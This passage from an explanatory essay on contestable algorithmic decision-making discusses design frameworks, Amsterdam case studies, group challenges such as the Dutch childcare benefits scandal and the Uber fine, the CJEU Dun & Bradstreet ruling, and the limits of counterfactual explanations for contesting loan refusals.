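Alfrink and colleagues define contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", with a procedural relationship between decision subjects and the people who control the system. This covers both the appeal and the design sense of contestability. In 2022 they had turned the existing literature into a framework for designers, with five features that a system should have:

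- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, such as a second program that checks the first one's decisions
- interactive control over automated decisions, so that people can correct them or add missing context
- explanations of the system's behaviour, which should also justify the decision
- human review and intervention requests
- tools for scrutiny by decision subjects or third parties

The other six items are things an organisation should do while it develops and runs the system:

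- ex-ante safeguards, such as assessing the likely harm before anyone builds anything
- agonistic approaches to machine-learning development, which let the people affected argue over data and goals
- quality assurance during development
- quality assurance after deployment, with appeals as one source of warnings
- risk mitigation strategies, such as teaching users what the system can't do
- third-party oversight, for instance by regulators or campaign groups

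The framework is based on a small number of papers, many of them theoretical, and its developers had not tested it. It is mainly useful as a checklist, and it is easiest to judge when applied to a particular case.

### One flagged home

People in Amsterdam who rent out their homes to tourists must meet certain conditions and tell the city. Neighbours and rental platforms report suspected violations, and inspectors can't investigate them all quickly. In 2019 the city proposed software that would estimate, after each report, how likely the home was to be an illegal holiday rental. The software would use records about the residents, the building and earlier cases, and officials would then decide whether to investigate. The pandemic delayed data collection, and the city had not deployed the system by January 2024, according to Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic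 Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*.

They wrote a fictional letter from the city warning of a penalty of up to 21,750 euros, along with the kind of explanation such a system might produce. Suppose an anonymous neighbour reports a woman who had only lent her flat to her sister, and she receives this letter. The five features could help her as follows.

| Feature | What it could mean for this home |
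|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A high score can't trigger a warning until an inspector has found evidence. |
| Interactive control | The inspector can overrule the score, and the owner can add her sister's visit to the file. |
| Explanations | The letter states the evidence against her and the rule she is supposed to have broken, as well as what raised the score. |
| Human review | She can argue her case with an official who has the power to withdraw the warning. |
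| Tools for scrutiny | A residents' group can find out how often the system flags legal homes, street by street. |

In the fictional explanation, the home's street raised the risk score most, by 3.87, followed by the report's anonymity, by 2.5. Neither is evidence that this woman did anything wrong. She can't change her street, much as the Finnish loan applicant could hardly change where he lived, and she can't question a neighbour whose name she doesn't know.

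The street's influence could also grow. If high scores send inspectors to certain streets, they will find more violations there, and recording them may raise those streets' scores further. The owner can win her case without noticing this, and the official who withdraws her warning may not notice it either. Somebody at the city has to look for it, so a system with four good features out of five could still be unfair to her street.

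### Lasting conflict and the wish for a ruling

One of the six practices is named after agonistic pluralism, a political theory that treats conflict between groups as a permanent and healthy part of democracy. Under this theory, opponents should accept each other's right to disagree, and any settlement is provisional. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024), who take the theory from the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe, write in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* that it underpins much of the research on contestable AI.

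Holiday rentals are an example of such a conflict. A pensioner who lets her spare room to pay her bills, a neighbour who can't sleep and a family that can't find a flat will disagree about how strict the city should be, however accurate its software is. An agonistic city would let them argue about what the software should look for, and would expect them to raise the question again later.

Alfrink and colleagues tried this idea in workshops with 18 practitioners. They drew an infographic that presented a public AI system as an "Agonistic Arena", and the practitioners used it to produce ten designs for making existing systems more contestable. The researchers also identified two ways of thinking about public AI that compete with the arena, and called them the Black Box and the Sovereign.

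A driver with a fine probably wants a quick, final ruling rather than an endless argument. Yurrita and colleagues' interviews give this some support, because participants generally put clearing up their own case before challenging the system. One participant wanted both sides to look for "a solution and a conclusion to the problem". An endless argument would also suit the city better than the driver, because the city has paid staff to argue its side.

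The objection is convincing for individual decisions but much less so for rules. A judge can make a final ruling that a driver owes nothing while residents keep arguing about whether the city should use camera cars. The theory becomes harmful only if a city offers a debate to someone entitled to a decision.

### What Amsterdam's civil servants expected to go wrong

The camera-car study used speculative design, in which designers portray a possible future to get people to discuss it. Alfrink and colleagues made a video of just under two minutes about a car that detects rubbish in the street, a use Amsterdam had piloted. They chose this use over parking because rubbish is banal but still matters to people.

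In the video, three things go wrong. People feel watched and avoid public spaces, the software mistakes someone's belongings for rubbish, and its predictions become outdated, so rubbish piles up where no truck comes. Residents then find out how the system works, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and agree with the city on what to do. The city labels the car with its purpose, discards personal data before transmission, has a person check the images and retrains the model regularly.

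The researchers showed this to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI, and interviewed them between May and September 2022. The civil servants broadly liked the idea but named 13 challenges, which the researchers grouped into civic participation, democratic control and the city's capacity.

Several said that contestability assumes confident, articulate citizens who know that software was involved. Some residents wrongly believed that the parking cars recorded people in the street. Officials get confused too. One described a model that scored 0.8 on a measure of how well the areas it marks in an image overlap with the correct ones. Colleagues had been calling this score 80 percent accuracy.

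A less obvious problem was what they called reporting inequality. Wealthy neighbourhoods report rubbish more often than poor ones and therefore get better service. The rubbish-spotting car was partly meant to correct this, since it covers every street whether or not anyone complains. If the city adjusted the software whenever a resident objected, the people who complain most would regain their advantage. Some civil servants thought a change was still justified if it benefited most residents. The same problem affects any system that learns from appeals, because appeals come from people with the time and confidence to write them.

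Even a valid objection can get lost as it passes between city departments. A complaint about parking may go from a district office to parking enforcement and then to an officer on the street. Staff who checked the software's output could report flaws to its developers through an internal system, but residents had no access to it, and the city had no way to use residents' objections as training data. When a new council changed a policy, nobody routinely updated the software that carried out the old one. Contracts with outside software suppliers typically ran for three years, and the city might have to wait for the next contract to demand changes.

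All this costs money. One respondent compared it to freedom of information requests, where the responsible staff were two years behind.

Residents could already complain to civil servants, object before an internal committee, and then turn to an ombudsperson and finally a judge. The respondents found these procedures slow, expensive and stressful for residents, whom the city tends to treat as offenders. One respondent called court review the "finishing touch", reasoning that if the case file contains the data behind a prediction, a judge who rules on the decision also implicitly rules on the model. Robodebt is a reason to doubt this, because the scheme continued despite the tribunal's rulings.

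From these accounts, Alfrink and colleagues drew a model with five loops. Residents elect politicians, whose policies become software, which helps make decisions about residents. In the first loop, a resident appeals against one decision. In the second and third, residents take part in developing the software or making the policy. In the last two, the city reviews all the appeals together and uses them to correct the software or the policy. For example, if drivers kept winning appeals over fines for unloading, the city could make the software wait longer before flagging a car, or change the parking rules.

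Amsterdam had concentrated on appeals and on participation in software projects. The last two loops would do what Facebook failed to do when Native Americans kept appealing over their names. They would also spare residents some work, because individual drivers wouldn't have to prove that the whole system is faulty.

The interviews show what officials expected to happen when someone contested a system, not what did happen. Ten of the 17 officials worked in urban innovation and research, and only two in the department responsible for parking. In the video, the city gives way to every objection, so it couldn't show how officials would respond to one they thought was wrong.

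### What homeowners wanted

In the summer of 2023, Yurrita and her colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, nine of them in the Netherlands, seven in Spain and the rest in the United States, Portugal, Germany and Canada. The participants read the warning letter, adapted to their own city, and then an information sheet about the software, though none had received such a letter in real life.

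All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, which they could not learn from the list of streets, floor areas and plus signs. "Don't give me these numbers," said one, who wanted to know what they had done wrong. The sheet explained the score, but the participants wanted evidence and a justification.

What participants would do next depended on their situation. Someone who had broken the rules would accept a properly reasoned warning, and someone with a licence would show it. Someone who had never rented out the home would struggle to prove that, and only in this situation did some participants begin to question the software. So a city can't conclude from few complaints about its software that it works well, because people will use a simpler way to clear their names if they have one.

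Participants' knowledge of AI mattered as well. Those who knew little about it mostly had no use for information about how the system worked. Those who knew more asked about the data, with bias and privacy in mind, and only those with experience of fairness in AI wanted to challenge the model or the way the city had developed it. Amsterdam's public register of algorithms explains, among other things, that this one is a "random forest", a model that combines many decision trees, but few homeowners could do anything with that information. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) counts transparency as meaningful only if it connects understanding with the possibility of action, which the register doesn't do for most homeowners.

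Participants also wanted support while they contested the decision. They generally preferred a human reviewer, ideally one who would listen and understood AI. Many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, because the city would know so much more than they did. Several thought they could challenge the software only as a group. One said they wouldn't try to discredit the system alone, but could form a consortium to do so if other people got the same letter.

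Finally, they wanted it to be clear who is responsible for the software's mistakes. They agreed that correcting these mistakes was not their job, and a few expected compensation for the time it would take. One suggested that the city should contact people before sending a warning, ask them whether the system was wrong, and stop it from flagging them again. Another pointed out that residents can't know which company built the software, so the city must take responsibility for it.

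These wishes conflict with what the civil servants said about staff and money. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that a city that saves money by automating first decisions may have to spend some of the savings on reviews, and may have to stop using the system if people can't contest it properly. This seems fair, but it could make the software much less attractive to a city that bought it to save money.

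All the participants had university degrees, and a few said that at home they would never have read the information sheet. People who receive such a letter in real life may therefore know less about the system than the participants did and contest less of it.

### When people need someone to go with them

Homeowners with degrees are among the people best able to contest a city's decisions. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied people with far fewer advantages who were seeking land ownership in rural India or affordable housing in American cities. These applicants faced serious barriers to exercising their rights, and intermediaries such as lawyers and NGO staff helped them follow up their applications and contest decisions.

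The homeowners imagined an intermediary as someone who makes the two sides of a dispute more equal. For the people in Karusala and colleagues' study, the help began earlier and had no fixed end. The researchers compare it to accompaniment, the global health idea of supporting people for as long as they need it. Defence lawyers give some of this support to people accused of crimes, but a family looking for a flat has no general right to a lawyer.

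The two groups also want different things from the state. A homeowner wants the city to leave her alone, so she loses nothing if it never follows up its warning. An applicant for housing loses something every week that the office does nothing, even if it never formally refuses her, and an appeal button doesn't help her when there is no decision to appeal. Karusala and colleagues therefore want the systems themselves to do more to prevent wrongful denials and to make those that occur easier to contest. A housing office could, for instance, have a person check every refusal before it goes out, which would also help applicants who would never have complained.

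### When groups contest a system

The best-known Dutch case shows why people sometimes need to challenge an algorithm as a group. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly demanded that parents repay childcare benefits, and its algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parent could not see this pattern from their own repayment letter. Parents, campaigners and official bodies exposed it over several years, an audit confirmed the discrimination, and the government resigned in 2021.

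This is one of the 43 challenges that Pi and colleagues traced. They began with 87 candidates from a database of AI incidents, press reports and two earlier studies, and kept those in which identifiable people made concrete demands of an identifiable institution. The institutions usually resisted. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, the airline denied responsibility, arguing that the bot was legally separate from the company and responsible for its own actions. Officials in Arkansas defended an algorithm that allocated home care by pointing out that some people had received more hours, although nearly half had their hours cut substantially.

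Institutions abandoned the system in 16 of the 43 cases, while people received compensation or got back what they had lost in only seven. Sixteen cases were still wholly or partly unresolved, and six had brought a symbolic result or none (some cases fall into more than one group). The sample probably contains too many abandoned systems, because many of the cases came from earlier studies that dealt partly with decisions to discontinue algorithms, so the share of abandoned systems is not a success rate.

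A group can also change an institution without helping the person who was harmed. In 2023, Detroit police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, not the software. A judge dismissed major parts of her lawsuit, but the case contributed to reforms in the police department. In the Robodebt case, the people harmed got help, but the institution did not change.

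Challenges succeeded fastest when the harm was obvious, the responsible party was clear, and the institution had an alternative. In 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40 percent of British A-level grades, and the government dropped it within days because it could go back to teachers' assessments. Protest and publicity helped, but achieved little where an institution had a lot to lose by giving in.

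Pi and colleagues describe success as often partial or reversible, but don't give a rate. Their city cases include both. A judge suspended facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022, and a court overturned the suspension the same year. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, after a campaign by 26 organisations. A 2024 lawsuit accused the police of evading the ban by having other people run the searches. In March 2024, voters had weakened the city's oversight by letting the police adopt surveillance tools first and seek approval within a year.

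Pi and colleagues therefore advise groups to treat enforcing a victory as a separate stage and to plan for it. That takes money and staff, which a permanent organisation is more likely to have than a few homeowners who met because they got the same letter.

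## A refused phone contract and the information needed to overturn a decision

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as a bad risk. The customer, whom the courts call CK, kept asking why, and her case eventually reached the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU).

The assessment came from a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment to CK. The agency objected that this was a trade secret but lost in court in October 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The information it gave her showed very good credit standing, although she was supposedly unable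 to pay 10 euros a month.

Winning did not get her an explanation. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. CK sued again, and this time the court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
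- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the agency had to disclose under European law.

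### A right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, except those that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Article 15 lets people see the personal data a company holds about them and, for automated decisions, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

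On 27 February 2025, the court held that the main purpose of the information required by Article 15 is to let people use their rights under Article 22, since nobody can properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Article 15 therefore contains a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company "actually applied". The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. For a credit profile, it may be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

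This is easier for a layperson to use than the expert's list, but harder to check. CK had already received information that contradicted the outcome, and the Vienna court feared that the right would be useless if companies could give false explanations. The CJEU held that if the agency had used a different profile for the refusal, CK was entitled to see that profile and learn why its result differed from the one she had received. She could also check her personal data under the general right of access. But the CJEU did not require an explanation complete enough for her to verify it herself.

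A company that considers the information a trade secret can no longer simply withhold it. The company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets generally defeat a request for access was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that consumers still have no direct right to the weightings. Even so, a European in the position of the Idaho plaintiffs, whose state called its budget formula a trade secret, could get an independent body to examine the formula.

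CK's refusal also involved two companies, and each could have blamed the other, because the agency had calculated the score but the phone company had refused the contract. The CJEU had dealt with this problem in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that produced scores but did not itself grant or refuse anything, as *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* explains. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. This puts the Article 22 duties on the agency, which knows how the score works.

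Credit agencies may find these duties expensive. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that having a person review all their scores, or a meaningful sample, could threaten their business model. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the ruling within two weeks.

The ruling did not get CK her phone contract. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the CJEU only interprets the law and the national court then has to decide the dispute. When the CJEU ruled, more than five years had passed since CK first won.

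### One refusal in two versions

The court's suggestion matches the counterfactual explanations that computer scientists usually offer. To generate one, a program searches for the smallest change to the person's data that would change the output. The search takes little computation and doesn't require looking inside the model. But even a true counterfactual may be useless for contesting a decision, depending on what went wrong.

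Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying and approves those above 70 percent. A woman applies and is refused. With her other details unchanged, the model would approve her from a monthly income of 2,400 euros. (All these numbers are invented.)

In the first version, she earns 3,000 euros, but the lender's database lists 2,000. The lender tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of 2,400. She sees at once that something is wrong and sends in her payslips. The lender then runs the application again.

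In the second version, she really earns 2,000 euros and all her data are correct. The model puts her chance of repaying at 60 percent, but 80 percent of people with exactly her details repay. The model learned from too few of them. She receives the same counterfactual, that she would have got the contract if she earned 400 euros more. This accurately reflects how the model works, but she cannot learn from it that the model underestimated her chance of repaying.

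The first version depends more on luck than it seems to. Huang and Grote discuss a similar applicant, Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the mistake, but many counterfactuals are true of any refusal. The bank could instead truthfully tell her that she would have got the mortgage with a larger deposit, and she would never discover the error. They conclude that the bank should simply show applicants their recorded data and ask whether it is correct. CK's general right of access, which the CJEU treated almost as an afterthought, is therefore better than a counterfactual for finding this kind of mistake.

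The second version also needs a qualification. Huang and Grote distinguish between evidence strong enough to trigger a review and evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and their definition of contestability requires only the first. In one of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he would not be if he weren't vegan. This seems reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case leaves him with too much iron, so the usual pattern probably doesn't apply to him.

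A faithful explanation can therefore help someone a model misjudges if she knows why she is an exception. Yaojun needed to know about iron, anaemia and his own illness. The loan applicant, however, knows only that she would repay, which every applicant can claim.

### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues prove how little such explanations establish. They first define two kinds of correct decision, both based on the lender's own standards. A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact the lender cares about, which is whether the applicant would repay, though nobody can know this in advance. A decision is epistemically correct if the lender approves the applicant exactly when the true probability of repayment, given the features the lender considers, is above its threshold.

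The woman's refusal is epistemically incorrect in both versions. In the second, her true chance of repaying is 80 percent, which is above the threshold of 70 percent. If an applicant had a true chance of 50 percent but would in fact have repaid, her refusal would be epistemically correct but normatively wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues chose the lender's own standards because most disputes never reach a court, so the applicant has to persuade the lender, and a lender should find it hard to reject an argument from its own principles.

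People usually judge an explanation by comparing it with their intuitions, one of which is that nearly identical applicants should get the same answer. If a counterfactual shows that a tiny change would have reversed the decision, the lender seems to have made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that it has, provided the intuition is right in this case, but the mistake may be in the answer for the nearly identical applicant rather than in the decision being explained.

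A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each applicant and is also her true chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve people above 0.5, but its bad model approves those between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 is refused and learns that she would have been approved at 0.26. She is right that the two cases are almost the same and that the model got one of them wrong, but the wrong decision is the approval at 0.26.

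They also found a case in a standard dataset of 1,000 real German credit records. Their model refused an applicant who had requested a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted a request for 1,382. It is absurd that asking for more money should help, but this doesn't show whether the model should have accepted the smaller loan or refused the larger one. The model was deliberately poor. Its accuracy was 68 percent on data in which 70 percent of applicants were good risks, so approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate. The example shows that such conflicts can occur, but not how common they are in the models banks use.

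The results for two other popular kinds of explanation are similar. LIME approximates a model near one applicant with a simple formula that gives each feature a positive or negative weight. If income has a negative weight where it should have a positive one, and the approximation is close enough, some probability nearby must be wrong, but all the decisions may still be right. In the example above, the model's estimate decreases between 0.5 and 0.7, where it should increase, but the model still correctly approves everyone in that range.

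Anchors are rules that almost guarantee the model's decision for similar people, such as "refuse if the loan runs for more than 31 months and the current account is low". An applicant may know a sound rule that conflicts with the anchor, such as that people with large savings should be accepted. If enough people similar to her fall under both rules, the model must have decided wrongly about some of them, but not necessarily about her.

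All of this depends on intuitions that are often wrong. A lender may refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set discrimination aside, so their theorems don't rule out using explanations to contest it. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had he been white, it doesn't matter whether the model estimated his abilities accurately, because the employer isn't allowed to consider his race at all. The Finnish loan applicant's counterfactual about being a woman worked the same way. The theorems therefore don't show that regulators should stop asking for counterfactuals.

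### Evidence about the applicant's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision.

One ground for contesting a decision is incorrect data. The original decision was wrong if three conditions all hold: the model is epistemically correct, the applicant can prove her true details, and the model would decide differently with them. If the model approved her only from an income of 3,200 euros, correcting her income from 2,000 to 3,000 would fix the record without getting her the loan. A lender could dispute that the model is epistemically correct, but only by arguing that its own model is unreliable. Applicants should be able to test the model with a limited number of other inputs to find out whether a correction would help.

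Another is disagreement between equally good models, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. A lender that repeated the training might get a model that is just as accurate overall but treats some applicants differently. Suppose the lender trains ten such models, and four approve the woman while six refuse her. Six are wrong about her if approval is correct, and four are wrong if refusal is correct, so a model drawn at random from this process has at least an estimated 40 percent chance of being wrong about her.

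With this, the applicant in the second version could at last argue that her refusal depended partly on luck. However, the argument is weaker than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest when they list it among the grounds for reversal. The bound is the smaller of two shares that add up to 100 percent, so it can never exceed 50 percent. It can show that the lender had little basis for confidence, but by itself it can't show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. That seems a good reason for a person to look at the application again, but hardly enough to grant the loan.

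The test can also miss the error completely. If all ten models learned from the same few people like her, they may all refuse her, and the estimated bound would then be zero.

The last kind is evidence the model never considered. A student whom software accuses of cheating can show her professor her drafts and handwritten notes. The loan applicant might show that for ten years she has paid rent higher than the loan instalments without missing a month. Freiesleben and colleagues call such evidence "overruling evidence" if it moves the probability across the lender's threshold. New evidence is the only one of the three kinds that can challenge a decision that was correct given the information the lender had.

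They support it with a theorem that perfectly calibrated decisions based on more evidence produce no more mistakes, on average, than decisions based on less. The theorem seems to need an extra condition, because its proof works only if the threshold is 50 percent. For example, if a lender requires a 70 percent chance of repayment and 100 applicants each have a 72 percent chance, it approves them all, and on average 28 default. New evidence then splits them into 50 people with a 69 percent chance and 50 with a 75 percent chance. The lender now refuses the first group, of whom 34.5 would have repaid on average, and approves the second, of whom 12.5 default on average. The average number of mistakes rises from 28 to 47.

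A lender that requires 70 percent regards a default as more than twice as bad as a lost customer. When mistakes are weighted that way, the new evidence makes the lender's decisions slightly better, so the principle behind the theorem still holds. But half of these applicants lost their loans because the lender learned more about them. An applicant who may choose what to submit will send only evidence that helps her, while a lender that searches for more may also find evidence that doesn't help her.

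There may be no model that can use the new evidence. The lender's software can't accept rent receipts, so a person has to decide how much they should count.

The following table compares what each kind of information does for the woman in the two versions.

| What she receives | Her income is recorded wrongly | Her data are right but the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A counterfactual about income | She notices the error | She learns that she should earn more |
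| A copy of her recorded data | She notices the error | She finds nothing to correct |
| The chance to test other inputs | She finds that her true income reverses the refusal | She finds out how the model behaves, but not whether it is right |
| Results from equally good models | They may all refuse her, because they use the same wrong income | If they disagree, she can ask for another look |
| The chance to add evidence | She sends payslips | She sends proof of ten years' rent |

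Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to most of this. They read the right to express a point of view as a right to submit more evidence, and the right to an explanation as broad enough to include testing other inputs and learning about disagreement between models. The CJEU confirmed the claim about recorded data, but the claims about testing and disagreement are more speculative. The court accepted that a company may tell people how other data would have changed the result, which is much less than letting them test inputs they choose or making the company train nine more models.

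Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that supporting challenges has considerable drawbacks. Access to the model may expose business secrets, and somebody has to read all the extra evidence. But they argue that if a company can't afford to support challenges, it is questionable whether it should automate the decision.

### Letting applicants ask their own questions

Huang and Grote want to keep counterfactuals but change who chooses them. If a company can choose among many true counterfactuals, it can pick one that is harmless to itself. For example, an employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that he would have got an interview if he had held a doctorate, and omit that he would also have got one if he had been white.

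Making the company disclose every suspicious counterfactual isn't practical. A model might reject both a white woman and a black man with an applicant's qualifications, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every feature and every combination of features. Two features need three tests, and ten need 1,023, even if each feature has only one alternative value.

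How useful a counterfactual is also depends on facts that only the applicant knows. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers rejected him after a personality test. The important counterfactual is that he would have got interviews with a better score. This proves little by itself, because a poor score might be a legitimate reason to reject someone. It becomes powerful when he adds that his illness lowered his score and that reports from earlier jobs show the illness did not affect his work. Another applicant with the same score might have no such reports.

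Huang and Grote therefore propose letting decision subjects query the model several times with counterfactuals they choose themselves. Behm could have asked about the personality test and then about other reasons he suspected. The woman with the wrongly recorded income could enter her actual income of 3,000 euros, see that the model approves her, and realise that the lender must have used a different figure. She would not have to rely on the lender to pick the right explanation.

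The number of queries has to be limited, because unlimited queries may allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. People therefore have to choose their few queries carefully, and many won't know which to choose. Behm knew about his illness but may not have realised that it was relevant to a personality test. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with unexplained headaches, who knows about her own life but not which part of it is causing them. Her doctor knows what to ask, and they suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge could play the same role for people who want to contest a decision.

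This is probably the most useful part of the proposal and certainly the most expensive. It resembles the help that homeowners in the Dutch study wanted from an independent third party. Huang and Grote also worry that people who understand a model can adjust their details to suit it, and that already privileged people will find this easiest. They leave open how much cost is acceptable, but say that counterfactuals should not be treated as a cheap solution that works without such support.

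The applicant in the second version may fail to overturn the decision even with a case worker. Queries show what the model would do with other inputs, but her inputs are already correct. She needs rent receipts and someone who can take them into account.

### Norms, procedures and a scale

In *A framework to contest and justify algorithmic decisions* (2021), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer try to give challengers a standard outside the model. They too distinguish justification from explanation. A justification must refer to a norm independent of the system and show that the norm applies to the case. They built a prototype, Algocate, that collects evidence for and against a decision, and tested it on credit decisions.

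An independent norm could help the misjudged applicant. If the lender had a rule against refusing people solely because of their income when they have repaid two earlier loans, she could cite it without proving anything about the model's probabilities. Freiesleben and colleagues like the idea but think it would be hard to implement, because someone would have to state all the norms in formal logic and rank the strength of every argument. Lenders often turn to machine learning because they can't write down such rules. A partial list of rules might still catch some bad refusals, but it couldn't show that the remaining refusals were justified.

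*Contestable Black Boxes* (2020), by Andrea Aler Tubella, Andreas Theodorou and colleagues, focuses more on the procedure after someone objects. It argues that reviewing a particular contested decision requires its own methods, and proposes combining established software engineering techniques with explicit rules. A reviewer could then check whether the decision complied with the rules without having to understand how the model reached it. This would suit an institution with clear rules, such as a welfare office. But in the second version of the loan refusal, the lender might have followed all its rules and still misjudged the applicant.

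In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025), Catarina Moreira and colleagues try to measure contestability. Their Contestability Assessment Scale combines more than twenty criteria into one score, and the framework behind it covers interfaces, technical design, legal processes and how an organisation works. That breadth makes it useful to companies that want to find gaps before launching a system. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the framework's definition of contestability includes risk analysis and accountability as well as reversing decisions.

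A combined score also has a weakness, because good marks in one area can make up for a failure in another. A lender with clear explanations, thorough documentation and a pleasant website could get a respectable total even if nobody there has the power to reverse a refusal. For an applicant, that failure outweighs the lender's strengths. Such a scale probably needs some criteria that a system must pass whatever its total.

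### What people thought of a loan decision

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), by Mireia Yurrita, Tim Draws and colleagues, tested how some of these features affect people's sense of fairness. The researchers gave 267 participants a loan scenario with either high or low stakes, and varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision.

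Explanations improved what the researchers call informational fairness, meaning whether people felt properly informed. Being able to contest the decision improved procedural fairness, meaning whether they thought the process was fair. Both contributed to how fair people found the decision overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

Contestability helped here, whereas in the moderation experiment no form of appeal improved users' opinions. It is unclear why the results differ, because the two studies used different scenarios and asked different questions. The result for human oversight is more surprising, given how often people ask for a human reviewer. People may care more about being able to get a person to reconsider than about whether a person takes part. In their comments, participants also expressed wishes that conflict, such as having a human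 involved but getting a quick decision, and having the lender consider personal circumstances while treating everyone consistently.

The study measured participants' perceptions rather than errors in the decisions, and none of them had lost a real loan. The applicant whose data was correct but who was assessed by a bad model might be satisfied with a clear explanation and never find out that she should have been approved.

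### Whether a person reviews the decision

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber. Between 2018 and 2022, software deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low passenger ratings, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers could not earn money on the platform while their accounts were deactivated. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) reports that no human checked for mistakes.

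The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists the legal grounds as Article 22 and Article 13, which requires companies to inform people when collecting their data. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, complained that drivers had received no warning and that a person should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal.

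The case began in France, where the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a collective complaint for more than 170 drivers in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Like the Dutch parents, the drivers were more effective as a group. But the fine came six years after their complaint, and it doesn't by itself restore anyone's account or lost income. It may well persuade other platforms to employ reviewers, which would help future drivers more than those who complained.

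Article 22 covers only decisions that software makes alone. If a person must review each deactivation in advance, the decision may no longer count as fully automated, and the driver could lose her specific rights to an explanation and to contest it. European regulators try to prevent this in their guidelines by requiring meaningful involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Whether an employee who approves hundreds of deactivations a day meets that standard depends on facts that a driver can't see from outside the company.

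Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers part of this gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone seriously affected by the decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, the article gives no right to human review or to contest the decision. In the second version of the loan refusal, the woman would get a better account of why the lender turned her down, but she would need another law to challenge the refusal.

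In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for lenders to automate decisions. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would remain, so more people might depend on them.

American states have experimented with similar rights. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required companies to give reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as lending and employment, let people correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. A person could have used the right to correct data to fix a wrongly recorded income. If the data was correct but the model had still misjudged them, they would have needed the appeal and a reviewer willing to consider information the model hadn't used.

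## Predictive coding in lawsuits

Someone who sues a company in an American federal court can demand far more information than a refused borrower can get from a lender. Before trial, in a process called discovery, each side must hand over the relevant documents the other requests, except privileged ones such as confidential letters to its lawyers. A worker who says her employer underpaid her can ask for records of her hours and for emails and messages about her pay. The employer then searches its own files and decides which documents answer her request.

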